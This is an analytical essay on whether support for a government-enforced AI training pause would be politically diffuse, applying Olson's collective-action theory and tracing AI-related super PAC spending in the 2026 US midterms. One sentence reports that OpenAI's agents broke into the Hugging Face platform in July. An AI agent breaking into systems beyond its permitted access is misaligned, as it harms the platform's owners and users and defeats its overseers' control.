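# Is the Constituency for AI Safety Really Diffuse?

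## Why is support for an AI pause said to be diffuse?

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, and a handful of companies build it. A pause would be a government-enforced halt or cap, lasting years, on training more capable models, while existing models stay in use. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A voluntary six-month stop needs the consent of a few laboratories, but a compulsory pause lasting years needs a law or treaty, and then people who will defend it through several elections while the companies under it press for repeal.

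The constituency for an AI pause is everyone who would act politically to obtain it or keep it. Sceptics commonly argue that this constituency would be weak, because a few companies would bear the costs of a pause while its benefits would be spread thinly across everyone. Political scientists would call the companies' interest concentrated, because each of the few has a stake large enough to give it reason to pay for political action. They would call the public's interest diffuse, because each of very many people has only a small stake, however large the total. The argument draws on a sixty-year-old, mostly American body of theory and gets a good deal right. But it leaves out several ways in which people with diffuse interests have organised anyway, some of which appear in the theory's founding text.

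### Who would pay and who would gain

The clearest losers from a pause would be the companies that train frontier models. They would forgo the income they expect from better models, and some of their training hardware would stand idle or go to other uses. Their investors, chip suppliers and data centre builders would lose too. But the companies could still sell existing models, so they would have money to fight the pause for as long as it lasted.

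In *Regulating AI*, Callander (2025) describes how an industry's market size becomes political strength. He says this strength depends on how many votes the industry and its value chain hold, where those votes are located, how sympathetic the public is, and how much money the industry has. As a warning, he cites the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor of the 2024 American election cycle. Callander is writing about regulation in general, and he worries that by the time lawmakers know which rules they want, the AI industry will be strong enough to stop them. A pause would stop the technology from advancing but would not reduce the industry's political strength.

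Some of the losses from a pause would also be diffuse. Everyone who would have used a better model for work, study or medical research would lose something, and most of them would never learn what they had missed.

The main benefit that advocates claim for a pause is a lower risk of catastrophe. Economists would call this a public good, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's enjoyment of it leaves as much for everyone else. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to AI safety as a whole. They expect both companies and countries to free ride, leaving others to provide a benefit they will receive anyway. If one country paused, people everywhere would share any safety gained, but rival countries that kept training AI would reduce it.

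The beneficiaries are also hard to identify. Someone whom a pause saves from a disaster ten years from now will never know it. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a textbook chapter for political analysts, gives "future victims of gun violence" as an example of a poorly organised group, since its members do not yet know who they are. The same is true of the future victims of an AI disaster. There may be narrower groups with more to gain than the average citizen, such as workers whose jobs a stronger model would threaten or residents beside a planned data centre. The claim that support is diffuse implies that such groups do not exist, are too small, or really want something else.

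### Olson's condition

The economist Mancur Olson gave the argument its modern form in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people with a common interest will not necessarily band together to pursue it, even when all of them are rational and agree on what they want. Students of politics before him had mostly assumed that they would. Olson's reasoning was that a member who pays for a shared good gets only a fraction of what the payment buys, and would get the good without paying if others supplied it.

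Let V be the total gain to the group, v the gain to one member, and C the cost of obtaining the good. The member has reason to act alone and pay the whole cost if v > C. This is the same as F > C/V, where F = v/V is the member's fraction of the gain. A group can therefore gain far more than the good costs and still have no member with reason to pay for it alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that a policy is worth $100 to each person in a country of 330 million, about the size of the United States, or $33 billion in total, and that a $50 million campaign would secure it. The country would gain $660 for every dollar spent, and an equal share of the bill would be about 15 cents each. Yet no one who stands to gain $100 will pay $50 million, and a 15-cent contribution makes no noticeable difference, so on Olson's reasoning the rational citizen sends nothing. In the algebra, each citizen's F is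 one in 330 million, far below C/V, which is about 0.15 per cent. A single donor who values the whole result at more than $50 million would have reason to fund the campaign alone, because for that donor v > C, and everyone else would get their $100 benefit free.

That donor need not personally receive $50 million in benefits. A foundation that values a stranger's gain of one dollar at a fifth of a cent would value the policy at $66 million, which is more than the $50 million required. (Olson was wary of stretching v this far, because if every gift counts as self-interest, the theory becomes true by definition and no evidence could refute it.) The example also assumes that the campaign is certain to work. If it raised the chance of success by only ten percentage points, the donor would have to value the result at more than $500 million.

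Sceptics contrast this with the position of the companies that would oppose the policy. If it cost five companies the same $33 billion in total, split equally, each would lose $6.6 billion and would have reason to pay for a $50 million counter-campaign on its own.

Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains enough to pay for the collective good alone, and latent if it is so large that no member's contribution noticeably affects any other member. Groups between these two are small enough for members to see who is paying, and they may or may not obtain the good. Larger groups do worse because each member gets a smaller fraction of the gain, a small subset is less likely to gain enough to pay for the good, and the group must spend more on organising before it obtains anything. Even a privileged group buys too little of it. A member who gets a hundredth of the total gain stops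 paying once an extra dollar brings the group less than $100, though the group would profit from every dollar that brought it more than $1.

Olson's theory predicts that business will be well represented among lobbies, and the figures available to him fitted this. Of 1,247 organisations in an index of Washington lobbies from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. In 2006, according to *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, corporations and trade or professional associations still made up about 52 per cent of the organised interests in a standard directory of Washington lobbyists. Olson expected taxpayers, consumers and the multitudes with an interest in peace to be among the groups that suffer in silence. Peace is probably the closest of these to an AI pause, because both benefit everyone by averting a disaster, and some opponents of each make their living from the alternative.

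### Where a pause sits in Wilson's table

People often credit Olson with the phrase "concentrated benefits, dispersed costs". His main concern, as Knowledge Problem's blog post *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* notes, was how interest groups manage to organise in the first place. The post gives the example of a football team that put together a $4 million lobbying campaign for public money towards a stadium, while opponents raised $20,000. In *The Politics of Regulation*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson (1980) developed a theory of how a policy's politics depend on who gains from it and who bears its costs, which can be summarised in a four-cell table. The examples below come from teaching slides by Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2001).

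| | Costs concentrated | Costs diffuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits concentrated** | Interest-group politics: organised groups on both sides (telecommunications) | Client politics: a few gain and everyone else pays a little (river and harbour works) |
| **Benefits diffuse** | Entrepreneurial politics: a few would pay, and someone has to mobilise the many who would gain (closing tax loopholes) | Majoritarian politics: little organisation on either side (welfare increases) |

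As the sceptics describe it, a pause belongs in the lower left cell, along with closing tax loopholes. Nearly all the organised groups there are opponents, and a policy usually needs a political entrepreneur, a politician or campaigner who finds it worthwhile to organise people who would not organise themselves. If the supporters of a pause turn out to be concentrated too, a pause moves to the upper left cell and becomes a matter of interest-group politics. That would not guarantee its success, but the companies would face opponents with staff, money and a reason to take part.

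One weakness of Wilson's axes is that who gains and who loses depends partly on politics, because lawmakers can write a policy so that it creates winners. A pause that came with a fund for displaced workers, for instance, would have concentrated beneficiaries that a bare ban on training would lack. *Assessing the Lay of the Land* therefore sorts groups by whether they are organised instead. The chapter defines an organised group as one that understands its interests, can turn them into a practical programme, can act together, and can reward or punish politicians.

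The chapter gives two American examples. The National Rifle Association combines a mass membership of gun owners with money from gun manufacturers, and Congress has repeatedly rejected stricter background checks at gun shows although about 80 per cent of voters in both parties favour them. The Occupy movement of 2011 had thousands of furious supporters but never agreed on a programme and, in the chapter's harsh judgement, had no effect on policy. A poll showing that most people would like a pause is therefore weak evidence that one will happen. Politicians do still sometimes act for an unorganised public because they fear it will start paying attention before the next election. But this works only while voters can connect a politician's decision with the thing that angers them, and public attention to AI may not last.

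### Ways out of free riding

Under Olson's condition, the simplest way out is a member large enough to provide the collective good alone, and that member can be a state. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that a great power might set and enforce AI safety standards in its own interest and also benefit everyone else, but they add that uncoordinated moves by great powers could make racing worse.

In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson also noted that a very large group might act as if it were privileged when the benefit it seeks is infinite or too large to calculate. Even a minute share of that benefit, or a tiny increase in its probability, could be worth more to a member than the member's share of the cost. Someone who thinks that frontier AI may well kill everybody sees a pause in roughly these terms. Olson doubted that this was the best way to analyse such movements, and the argument applies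 only to people who hold the belief and act on it. Still, people who cite Olson to argue that a pause is unlikely mention this footnote surprisingly seldom.

His main answer was the selective incentive, a benefit only for those who join or a penalty only for those who refuse. It must be worth more to the member than the member's share of the cost, or it changes nobody's mind. Trade unions used the penalty, since nobody can free-ride in a workplace where everyone must belong. The American Medical Association relied more on benefits. It defended its members against malpractice suits and published journals that doctors needed for their work. In a Michigan survey, 89 per cent of doctors received its main journal.

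An organisation that holds its members in this way can spend some of their dues on politics, which Olson called a by-product. Workers join a union for wages or because they must, and their dues also fund its lobbying. Unlike the doctors' association, the association of American university professors published few technical journals, because separate learned societies did that, and it never had anything like the doctors' political power. Olson wrote that the National Farmers Organization would tend to refute his theory if it succeeded without violence or selective incentives. It had tried to recruit members without offering insurance or other business services, and to raise prices by persuading farmers to hold back their produce, but its attempts had so far failed.

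In by-product lobbying, members stay in an organisation for reasons other than its lobbying, so its leaders can sometimes use its power for ends the members do not share. A union's leaders could therefore campaign for a pause that few members had asked for, and could drop the campaign just as easily.

A group can also be funded by a patron, a rich donor, foundation or institution that pays for what the group's beneficiaries would not fund themselves. The political scientist Jack Walker surveyed American national associations in the early 1980s and found that many of them, especially citizens' groups, had started with money from foundations, wealthy individuals, governments or other organisations. In the illustrative example, the patron is the donor who values the whole $33 billion result at more than $50 million. The group then doesn't have to persuade 330 million people, but it depends on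 very few decisions, and a patron who loses interest can quickly close it.

Olson wrote that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for philanthropic lobbies, by which he meant those that speak for people other than their own supporters. An AI safety organisation that lives on foundation grants is close to being one, so the usual argument against a pause's prospects applies Olson's theory to a case he had set aside. He did think that groups working for admittedly lost causes were insignificant, which was a reasonable view of mass movements in politically quiet countries in 1965. The civil-rights, anti-war, environmental and women's movements have since shown that large numbers of people will sustain an organisation for years with little to gain from it personally.

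In *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), the sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver explained how that can happen without most people becoming generous. People differ widely in how much they care and how much they can give, and a few unusually motivated and resourceful people may be enough. Where the good costs the same however many people enjoy it, a larger population helps because it contains more of these people. In the case of the $50 million campaign, if one person in 100,000 would give $16,000, a country of 330 million has 3,300 such donors, who would raise $52.8 million, while a country of 3.3 million has 33, who would raise $528,000. Organisers still have to find these donors and bring them together, and each donor must believe that the others will pay. A pause may be hard to fund this way because the first few million dollars may produce no visible result.

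Trumbull (2012), in *Strength in Numbers*, goes further and finds that diffuse interests have won quite often, contrary to the view that they are feeble. He argues that their main difficulty is legitimation, rather than organisation. They must convince lawmakers that their aims are more legitimate than industry's. They do this through what he calls legitimacy coalitions, unlikely alliances of activists, regulators and parts of industry around a story that ties a group's demand to a wider public interest, such as protection from harm. His cases include farm policy in Europe and drug policy in the United States, so this evidence, unusually, is not all American.

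The example of drug regulation applies only partly to a pause. Supporters of a pause also argue that it would protect people from harm. But a drug regulator lets approved drugs onto the market, and a manufacturer can accept that and even profit from the public trust it creates. Drug approval is much closer to guardrails than to a pause, because guardrails such as testing, audits, reporting and liability rules let frontier development continue. An industry ally for a pause would have to be a company that gains when the leading developers stop advancing.

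### Does the richer side win?

If both sides organise, the companies will probably still have more money. Political scientists disagree about how much that matters, but the most careful American evidence suggests that the richer side has a smaller advantage than most people expect.

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) sampled the issues lobbyists actually work on, because famous fights are unrepresentative. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, with the busiest most likely to be selected, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the issue he or she had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues from 1999 to 2002, some of them very obscure. Using more than 300 interviews and a search of public documents, they identified 2,221 advocates and grouped those who wanted the same outcome on an issue into sides, 214 in all. About 40 per cent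 of the advocates were government officials. They tracked each issue over two Congresses, about four years.

Policy stayed the same on almost seven in ten issues during the first two years, and on about six in ten after four years. When policy did change, the change was substantial more than twice as often as it was modest.

To test the effect of money, Baumgartner and colleagues built an index of each side's resources from ten measures, including lobbyists, lobbying expenditure, campaign contributions, former officials on the payroll and the number of members. The index correlated only weakly with success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Having allies from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies made no measurable difference either. They conclude that resources explain less than five per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.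 The University of North Carolina's magazine *Endeavors* reported that the side with more lobbyists, donations and money wins only half the time.

This doesn't prove that money is useless, and Baumgartner himself told the magazine that "it's not that money doesn't matter". In the study, corporations and trade and professional associations each averaged about $1 million in lobbying spending, unions about half that, and citizens' groups less than a fifth. Businesses also had more than twice as many high-level allies in government as citizens' groups did. The correlation is weak partly because strong lobbying on one side tends to provoke strong lobbying on the other. Businesses also disagree among themselves, and a review for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, stresses the book's finding that companies and citizens' groups are not always on opposite sides. Earlier rounds of lobbying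 have also settled many questions, so existing policy may reflect old victories of the rich even when this year's campaign fails.

A limit that matters more for a pause is that the study sampled only issues on which at least one organisation was already lobbying. Interests that never organised, which are the ones Olson wrote about, left no lobbying report to sample. The fieldwork also took place before super PACs existed, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the result with a study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who compared more than 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls with the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten top lobbying industries. The groups' positions predicted policy much better than public opinion did. Both findings can be true if extra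 money adds little once two organised sides are fighting, but a public with no organisation loses to almost anybody. In that case, supporters of a pause would gain much more from getting organised at all than from matching the companies' spending.

The strongest pattern in the data of Baumgartner and colleagues is that the policy already in force has an advantage. This works against a pause until it becomes law, and then works in its favor, because the companies would have to assemble a majority for repeal. The size of that benefit depends on how lawmakers write the pause. If it expires on a set date, as some of the trade and farm legislation in the study did, supporters must win again. If it depends on an agency to set limits and inspect data centres, opponents can weaken it through budgets and appointments without repealing it. Opponents would also not give up quickly, since lobbying lasted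 at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues in the study.

### What to ask of each group

How long a group will keep supporting a pause therefore matters as much as the group's size. A group that is rich, angry and well organised in 2026 can still be of no use when a pause is in its fifth year. Three questions help predict whether a group's support will last.

Many demands that sound like opposition to AI could be met without a pause, through a payment, a contract clause, a different site for a building, or guardrails. If a group's members would drop their opposition once companies conceded everything they asked for short of stopping, their interest may be highly concentrated, but it is not an interest in the pause itself.

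A pause could remove some groups' grievance or the income that sustains their campaigns. A group that recruits on alarm at each new model may struggle when no new models arrive, and a donor may decide that the job is done and move the money elsewhere. Other grievances would survive a pause. For example, an employee whose firm is replacing staff with existing models would still have the same complaint.

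An organisation can survive years when its political cause gets little attention if its members have other reasons to belong. Doctors, for example, had reason to keep paying dues to their association for its journals and its help in court, whatever Congress was debating. But such an organisation can also give up on a pause without losing members, so its durability helps only if keeping the pause is in its own interest.

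## Which side spent more on AI politics in 2026?

Groups that want stricter AI rules spent more on the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than the main network that opposes them. Every published count that separates the two camps puts the stricter camp ahead, by amounts ranging from about $5 million to more than $16 million. This counts against the expectation that a few companies will outspend a scattered public. But the rules these groups want are guardrails, not a pause on AI development, and one of their largest donors is a company whose work a pause would stop.

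### The two camps

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs that began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), it opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development". Its main donors are Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, his wife Anna, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI. It supports Democrats through the committee Think Big and Republicans through the committee American Mission. Its central demand is preemption, a federal law that would block states from making or enforcing their own AI rules.

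The plan came from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily in 2024. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the model as collecting an enormous fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding allies in both parties.

Two former congressmen, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First a few months later as a counterweight. Its main organization is Public First Action, a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. The nonprofit works with two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. By the end of June it claimed to have raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its best-known donor is Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

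Smaller groups joined the same side in 2026. Two Democratic operatives started Guardrails Alliance in June to oppose candidates who take the industry's money. In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) puts its fundraising at $11.7 million. Its backers include AI company employees and two teachers' unions, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. One of the unions is the university professors' association that Olson used as an example of political weakness. Another new group, Tomorrow Together, attacked Republicans over AI in close races. Gage calls these two groups populists because they object mainly to who controls AI rather than to the technology.

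### What each count includes

Most counts start from independent expenditures, the money a group spends for or against a named candidate without coordinating with a campaign. Groups report this spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The news site Transformer adds it up for committees it chose for their known ties to the AI industry (*About This Tracker*). Gage used that tracker three days after the election. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) gave a figure in mid-October for Leading the Future and its affiliates alone.

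Other counts include different spending. Sledge added up what the two main networks spent in the primaries. Curi's figure combines safety groups with individual donors. CNBC's figures, relayed in UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, cover the primaries and the general election up to 20 October. The broadest of these federal counts comes from Molly White's tracker, Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the tracker's total after the vote. Bloomberg's post-election count, carried by NDTV Profit, uses the figure Public First gave for its own spending.

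| Count | Up to | Industry side | Safety side | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit | After the election | At least $54M | More than $63M | The two main networks |
| Transformer, in Gage | 6 November | $27.9M | $44.4M | Independent expenditures in federal races |
| Hashim and Irwin | Mid-October | $28.4M | Not counted | Leading the Future and affiliates |
| CNBC, in UA.News | 20 October | About $34M | $39M | Primaries and general election, added together |
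| Curi | Mid-October | Not counted | $48M | Safety groups and individual donors |
| Sledge | Late October | $50.7M for both sides | (same total) | The two main networks, primaries only |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | 5 November | $79M for both sides | (same total) | 68 House and Senate seats |

Bloomberg's figure for Leading the Future is almost twice Transformer's. TechCrunch found that the network spent $27.38 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, and Stan cites a *Wired* estimate of about $10 million for the general election, which brings the total to about $37 million. Some of the remaining gap is spending on state races, which federal trackers leave out. For example, the network spent more than $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, who was running for governor of Florida. Salaries, polling and adverts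 about policy do not count as independent expenditures either. The accounts are also hard to follow because Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) notes a watchdog's allegation that this broke disclosure rules.

Public First's $63 million figure warrants at least as much caution. The safety and populist committees in Transformer's tracker reported a combined $44.4 million, so at least $18 million of Public First's claimed total is not in the tracker. Some of that money went to other committees, including $3 million to a super PAC that supported Scott Wiener, a California state senator who wrote AI safety laws. Some may have paid for adverts that discussed policy without asking for votes.

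Transformer's industry total fell slightly between mid-October and 6 November, although the network was still spending. The tracker replaces earlier filings with amended ones, and the two totals may not cover exactly the same committees, so a difference of half a million dollars means little. All totals are provisional until the committees file their post-election reports, which are due on 3 December.

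Announced money is a worse guide than any of these. Leading the Future had announced more than $125 million by February 2026, but Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) found only $50.1 million in its filings for the previous year. The network later spoke of $140 million. Reuters traced $75 million to the Brockmans, Andreessen, Horowitz and the venture firm. That nearly matches the $54 million that Bloomberg counted as spent plus the $20 million or so left in the bank. If so, the network received little more than half of what it advertised. (The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) linked $100 million to the venture firm, which would leave a large sum unexplained.)

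Most of these counts leave out some of the industry's spending. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) cites a watchdog's estimate that more than $20 million, mostly from Meta and Google, had gone to state-level races by August. Brockman separately gave $25 million to President Trump's super PAC (Schouten, 2026, *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile*). *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and the Brockmans $50 million over the whole election cycle, mostly to Republicans. Together, they gave $166 million, more than twice what all the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate seats.

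Not all of that should count as AI money. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm is also a leading donor to Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, and a gift to a party buys goodwill on taxes and other issues. But the safety side led only in spending to elect or defeat candidates for Congress over their views on AI. In political giving as a whole, the industry's donors were far ahead.

### The fight over Alex Bores

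The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers much of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner would almost certainly go to Congress. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had worked for the software company Palantir, entered the race in October 2025. He had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents.

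Leading the Future made Bores its first target a month later. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed that Bores was far from being the front-runner and that the attack boosted his campaign. An early advert claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). Bores answered that the industry was terrified of him.

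Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reported that the network had spent $1.95 million on adverts against Bores by the time of a poll in March. The poll put him on 20 per cent, one point ahead of Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator. Public First Action, which was supporting Bores, supplied the poll, so it is weak evidence that he was ahead, but he had at least become a serious candidate.

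The safety side then outspent its opponent by more than two to one. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million in total. Jobs and Democracy spent between $13 million and $15 million for Bores, depending on the count, and smaller groups brought the total on his side to almost $19 million. The newly formed Guardrails Alliance contributed $285,000. Tech Influence Watch recorded purchases of television time, newspaper adverts, digital billboards and a billboard truck in the last ten days before the vote. Rogelberg (2026) calculated in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that the two sides spent about $27 million altogether. Sledge's lower figure of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks.

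On 23 June Lasher won by 39 per cent to 35. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either. He then promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores, and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing one supporter of AI rules, but another won, and Public First's preferred candidate lost.

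Nobody knows how much difference the money made. Observers expected Lasher to win, and he had a $10 million contribution from Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI bill could conclude from the New York race that the industry may spend $8 million to oppose them, but that someone else may spend twice as much to support them.

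The race also distorts the national comparison. By Transformer's count, the safety side outspent the industry side by $16.5 million. Excluding New York's 12th district, the safety side spent about $25 million and the industry side nearly $20 million, a lead of less than $6 million. About two-thirds of the safety side's national lead therefore came from one primary, which its candidate lost.

### The reaction among OpenAI's staff and donors

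Bores's defeat increased funding for the campaign against Leading the Future and reduced funding for Leading the Future itself. OpenAI employees objected to the role of their president, Brockman, in the network, and he withdrew from a planned second gift of $25 million. The company said the Brockmans had given in a personal capacity. Meanwhile, current and former OpenAI employees helped fund Guardrails Alliance.

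Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October and said he would not give again. Hashim and Irwin found that Leading the Future had reported no new donations in the third quarter. By then OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

The primary was probably only part of the reason. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, and other incidents kept AI safety in the news through the autumn. Hashim and Irwin also give some credit to their own publication's reporting on Brockman, a claim readers may want to discount a little.

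Some safety donors gave in response to the industry's money. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would stop speaking about AI if a rich and ruthless group was waiting to attack them. This fits the finding of Baumgartner and colleagues that heavy lobbying on one side tends to provoke lobbying on the other.

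Olson's arithmetic treats a company as a single actor that compares its gain with the cost of a campaign. Brockman's retreat suggests that this is too simple for AI companies, which depend on a small number of highly skilled people who can leave if they object to the company's political spending. But the employees were objecting to a campaign against guardrails. They might be much less willing to protest against a campaign to prevent a pause, because a pause would threaten their own work and the value of their shares.

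### Why the win rates say little

Of the 17 congressional candidates Public First supported, 10 won their seats (59 per cent). Leading the Future supported 48, of whom 41 won (85 per cent), with two of its races still uncalled when Bloomberg counted. On these figures, Leading the Future looks considerably more effective, although it spent less.

Most of the difference comes from the choice of candidates. A group that gives money to 48 candidates who each have an 85 per cent chance of winning anyway should expect about 41 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future chose many such candidates. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described the super PAC's support for Senate candidates in Louisiana and Oklahoma who were already front-runners with the president's endorsement. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs'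 direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October.

The network lost the competitive general-election races it entered. Gage lists three, including a Senate race in South Carolina where two of its committees spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. These defeats also prove little, because all three candidates were Republicans and Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans that night. Public First's results also split by party, with its Democrats winning and most of its Republicans losing.

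The populist groups have the most striking record, since all 11 of their targets lost. Both groups targeted the same Ohio senator, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine of them were Republicans, in a terrible year for Republicans. The tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman in Los Angeles, lost to a challenger from his left. The national swing cannot explain his defeat, but one race is not enough to show that Guardrails Alliance's adverts caused it.

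A better test would be how the winners vote in Congress, compared with how they would have voted without the money. Early signs are unfavourable for Leading the Future. Donalds backed state AI regulation after the network ran ads for him. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. The network also spent $200,000 on a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

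The money may still have bought influence. A lawmaker in a safe seat could serve for decades, and one who takes the industry's calls is useful to it even if he sometimes votes against it. The network may also have frightened candidates into silence, an effect that win rates don't measure.

### Lobbying and the price of blocking a law

The election totals exclude lobbying, which means persuading lawmakers and officials directly. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) describes it as the continuation of election spending once candidates take office. The averages in the study by Baumgartner and colleagues showed that companies have long outspent citizens' groups on lobbying. This is partly because American tax law limits how much charities may lobby, which is also why advocates set up separate nonprofits such as Public First Action.

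Lobbying disclosures are harder to divide into sides than election spending. Organisations must report to Congress every quarter how much they spent and which issues they raised, but not what position they took. If Anthropic lobbied for compulsory testing and OpenAI lobbied for a single national rulebook, their filings could look much the same. A total for "AI lobbying" would exaggerate the money spent against guardrails. It might be a more accurate measure of the money spent against a pause, if both companies opposed one.

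The industry also needs less influence to stop a law than its opponents need to pass one. A federal bill normally needs a majority of the House, 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the president's signature. 41 senators can therefore block a bill. If the president vetoes it, just over a third of either chamber can sustain the veto.

Money can do more to block a bill than to pass it. Suppose a hypothetical bill has a 70 per cent chance of getting through each of the House, the Senate and the White House, and that the three are independent. Its overall chance is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Opponents who cut its chance in the Senate to 20 per cent reduce the overall chance to about 10 per cent. Supporters who make Senate passage certain raise the overall chance only to 49 per cent, and to raise it further they have to improve the bill's chances in the House or the White House.

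Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made a similar point after the election when he said that AI regulation could not pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He was advising his opponents to build a broad coalition, but the same threshold also lets his own side block regulation without a majority.

But Congress would also have to pass a law to preempt state AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing those rules from a budget bill. As long as Congress does nothing, states can keep legislating. Rogelberg thinks the resulting patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First, even though a slow Congress favours Leading the Future. The industry can bypass the Senate through the president, whose December 2025 executive order seeks to block states from enforcing their AI rules.

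Supporters of a pause can't rely on the states when Congress is deadlocked. States can require companies to publish safety plans, and companies will often comply nationwide because it is easier. But if a state tried to halt training, companies would mostly move it elsewhere, so a pause needs a federal law and the votes in Congress to pass it.

### How much of the money supports a pause?

Public First spent the most on the campaign of Bores, who wrote a law about disclosure and incident reports. Bores lost, but the candidates who won with Public First's support include Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote a broad AI law in Colorado. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman and one of Public First's main beneficiaries, has promised to regulate chatbots and demand technical standards. These measures are all guardrails, and a company that met every requirement could keep training larger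 models.

Anthropic's proposals go further than most. When it announced its second gift of $20 million to Public First Action in July, Anthropic (2026) said that transparency was no longer enough. It wants compulsory testing, independent evaluation, strong security and civil penalties. It also wants governments to eventually be able to slow or block the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

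That last power is the closest any large donor here comes to proposing a pause. But it applies to the deployment of particular dangerous models, whereas a pause would stop the training of all more capable models, including those that might have passed the tests. In the same statement, Anthropic asked for tighter export controls on chips so that America keeps its lead in AI. A company with that aim would have an obvious reason to object to any pause that didn't also bind China.

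Anthropic's two gifts total $40 million, but the election totals should exclude them because the company gave both on condition that Public First Action not use them to influence any candidate's election. The gifts can still increase election spending indirectly. If the nonprofit had planned to spend $20 million of its general funds on policy work, for example, a restricted gift of $20 million could pay for that work and free the general funds for elections. Under these terms, however, Anthropic cannot pay for an election campaign that the nonprofit's other donors would not fund.

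The motives of individual donors are harder to establish. Some of the AI researchers and effective altruists who donated may well privately favour a pause. But donors told Curi they mainly feared that the industry would silence candidates on an unpopular technology, and that specific policy positions were not their main concern. A donor with that fear might support a pause, oppose it or have no view.

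None of the money in these counts can be traced to a campaign for a pause. Pause supporters gave at most $44.4 million of Transformer's total, which is the amount from the safety and populist committees. Their actual share must be far smaller, because that amount includes money from people who want transparency, testing or the defeat of Republicans. Abdul El-Sayed, now senator-elect for Michigan, came closer than any other politician to demanding a pause when he called in October for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI systems that improve themselves. Gage does not credit his win to Public First.

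The spending shows that a cause with diffuse benefits can attract tens of millions of dollars, which Olson's simplest model would not predict. This is partly because the industry is divided. White told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition" between OpenAI and Anthropic. That rivalry gave the safety side a rich ally on guardrails, with its own reasons to oppose Leading the Future.

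A pause would put OpenAI and Anthropic in the same position. Campaign Legal Center already counts them together in its total of more than $180 million that AI developers, executives and investors had given to political groups by September. That total is a misleading measure of opposition to guardrails, but it may be a fair guide to who would have something to lose from a pause. Public First Action would have to decide whether to support halting the business of Anthropic, which provided a quarter of its first $80 million. Leading the Future, which held back in 2026 and finished with about $20 million unspent, would have a far better reason to spend it. Both companies are also preparing to sell shares to the public, in offerings that Reuters expects to be among the largest ever, and are promising investors models that a pause would forbid them to train.

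## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and would they keep paying during a pause?

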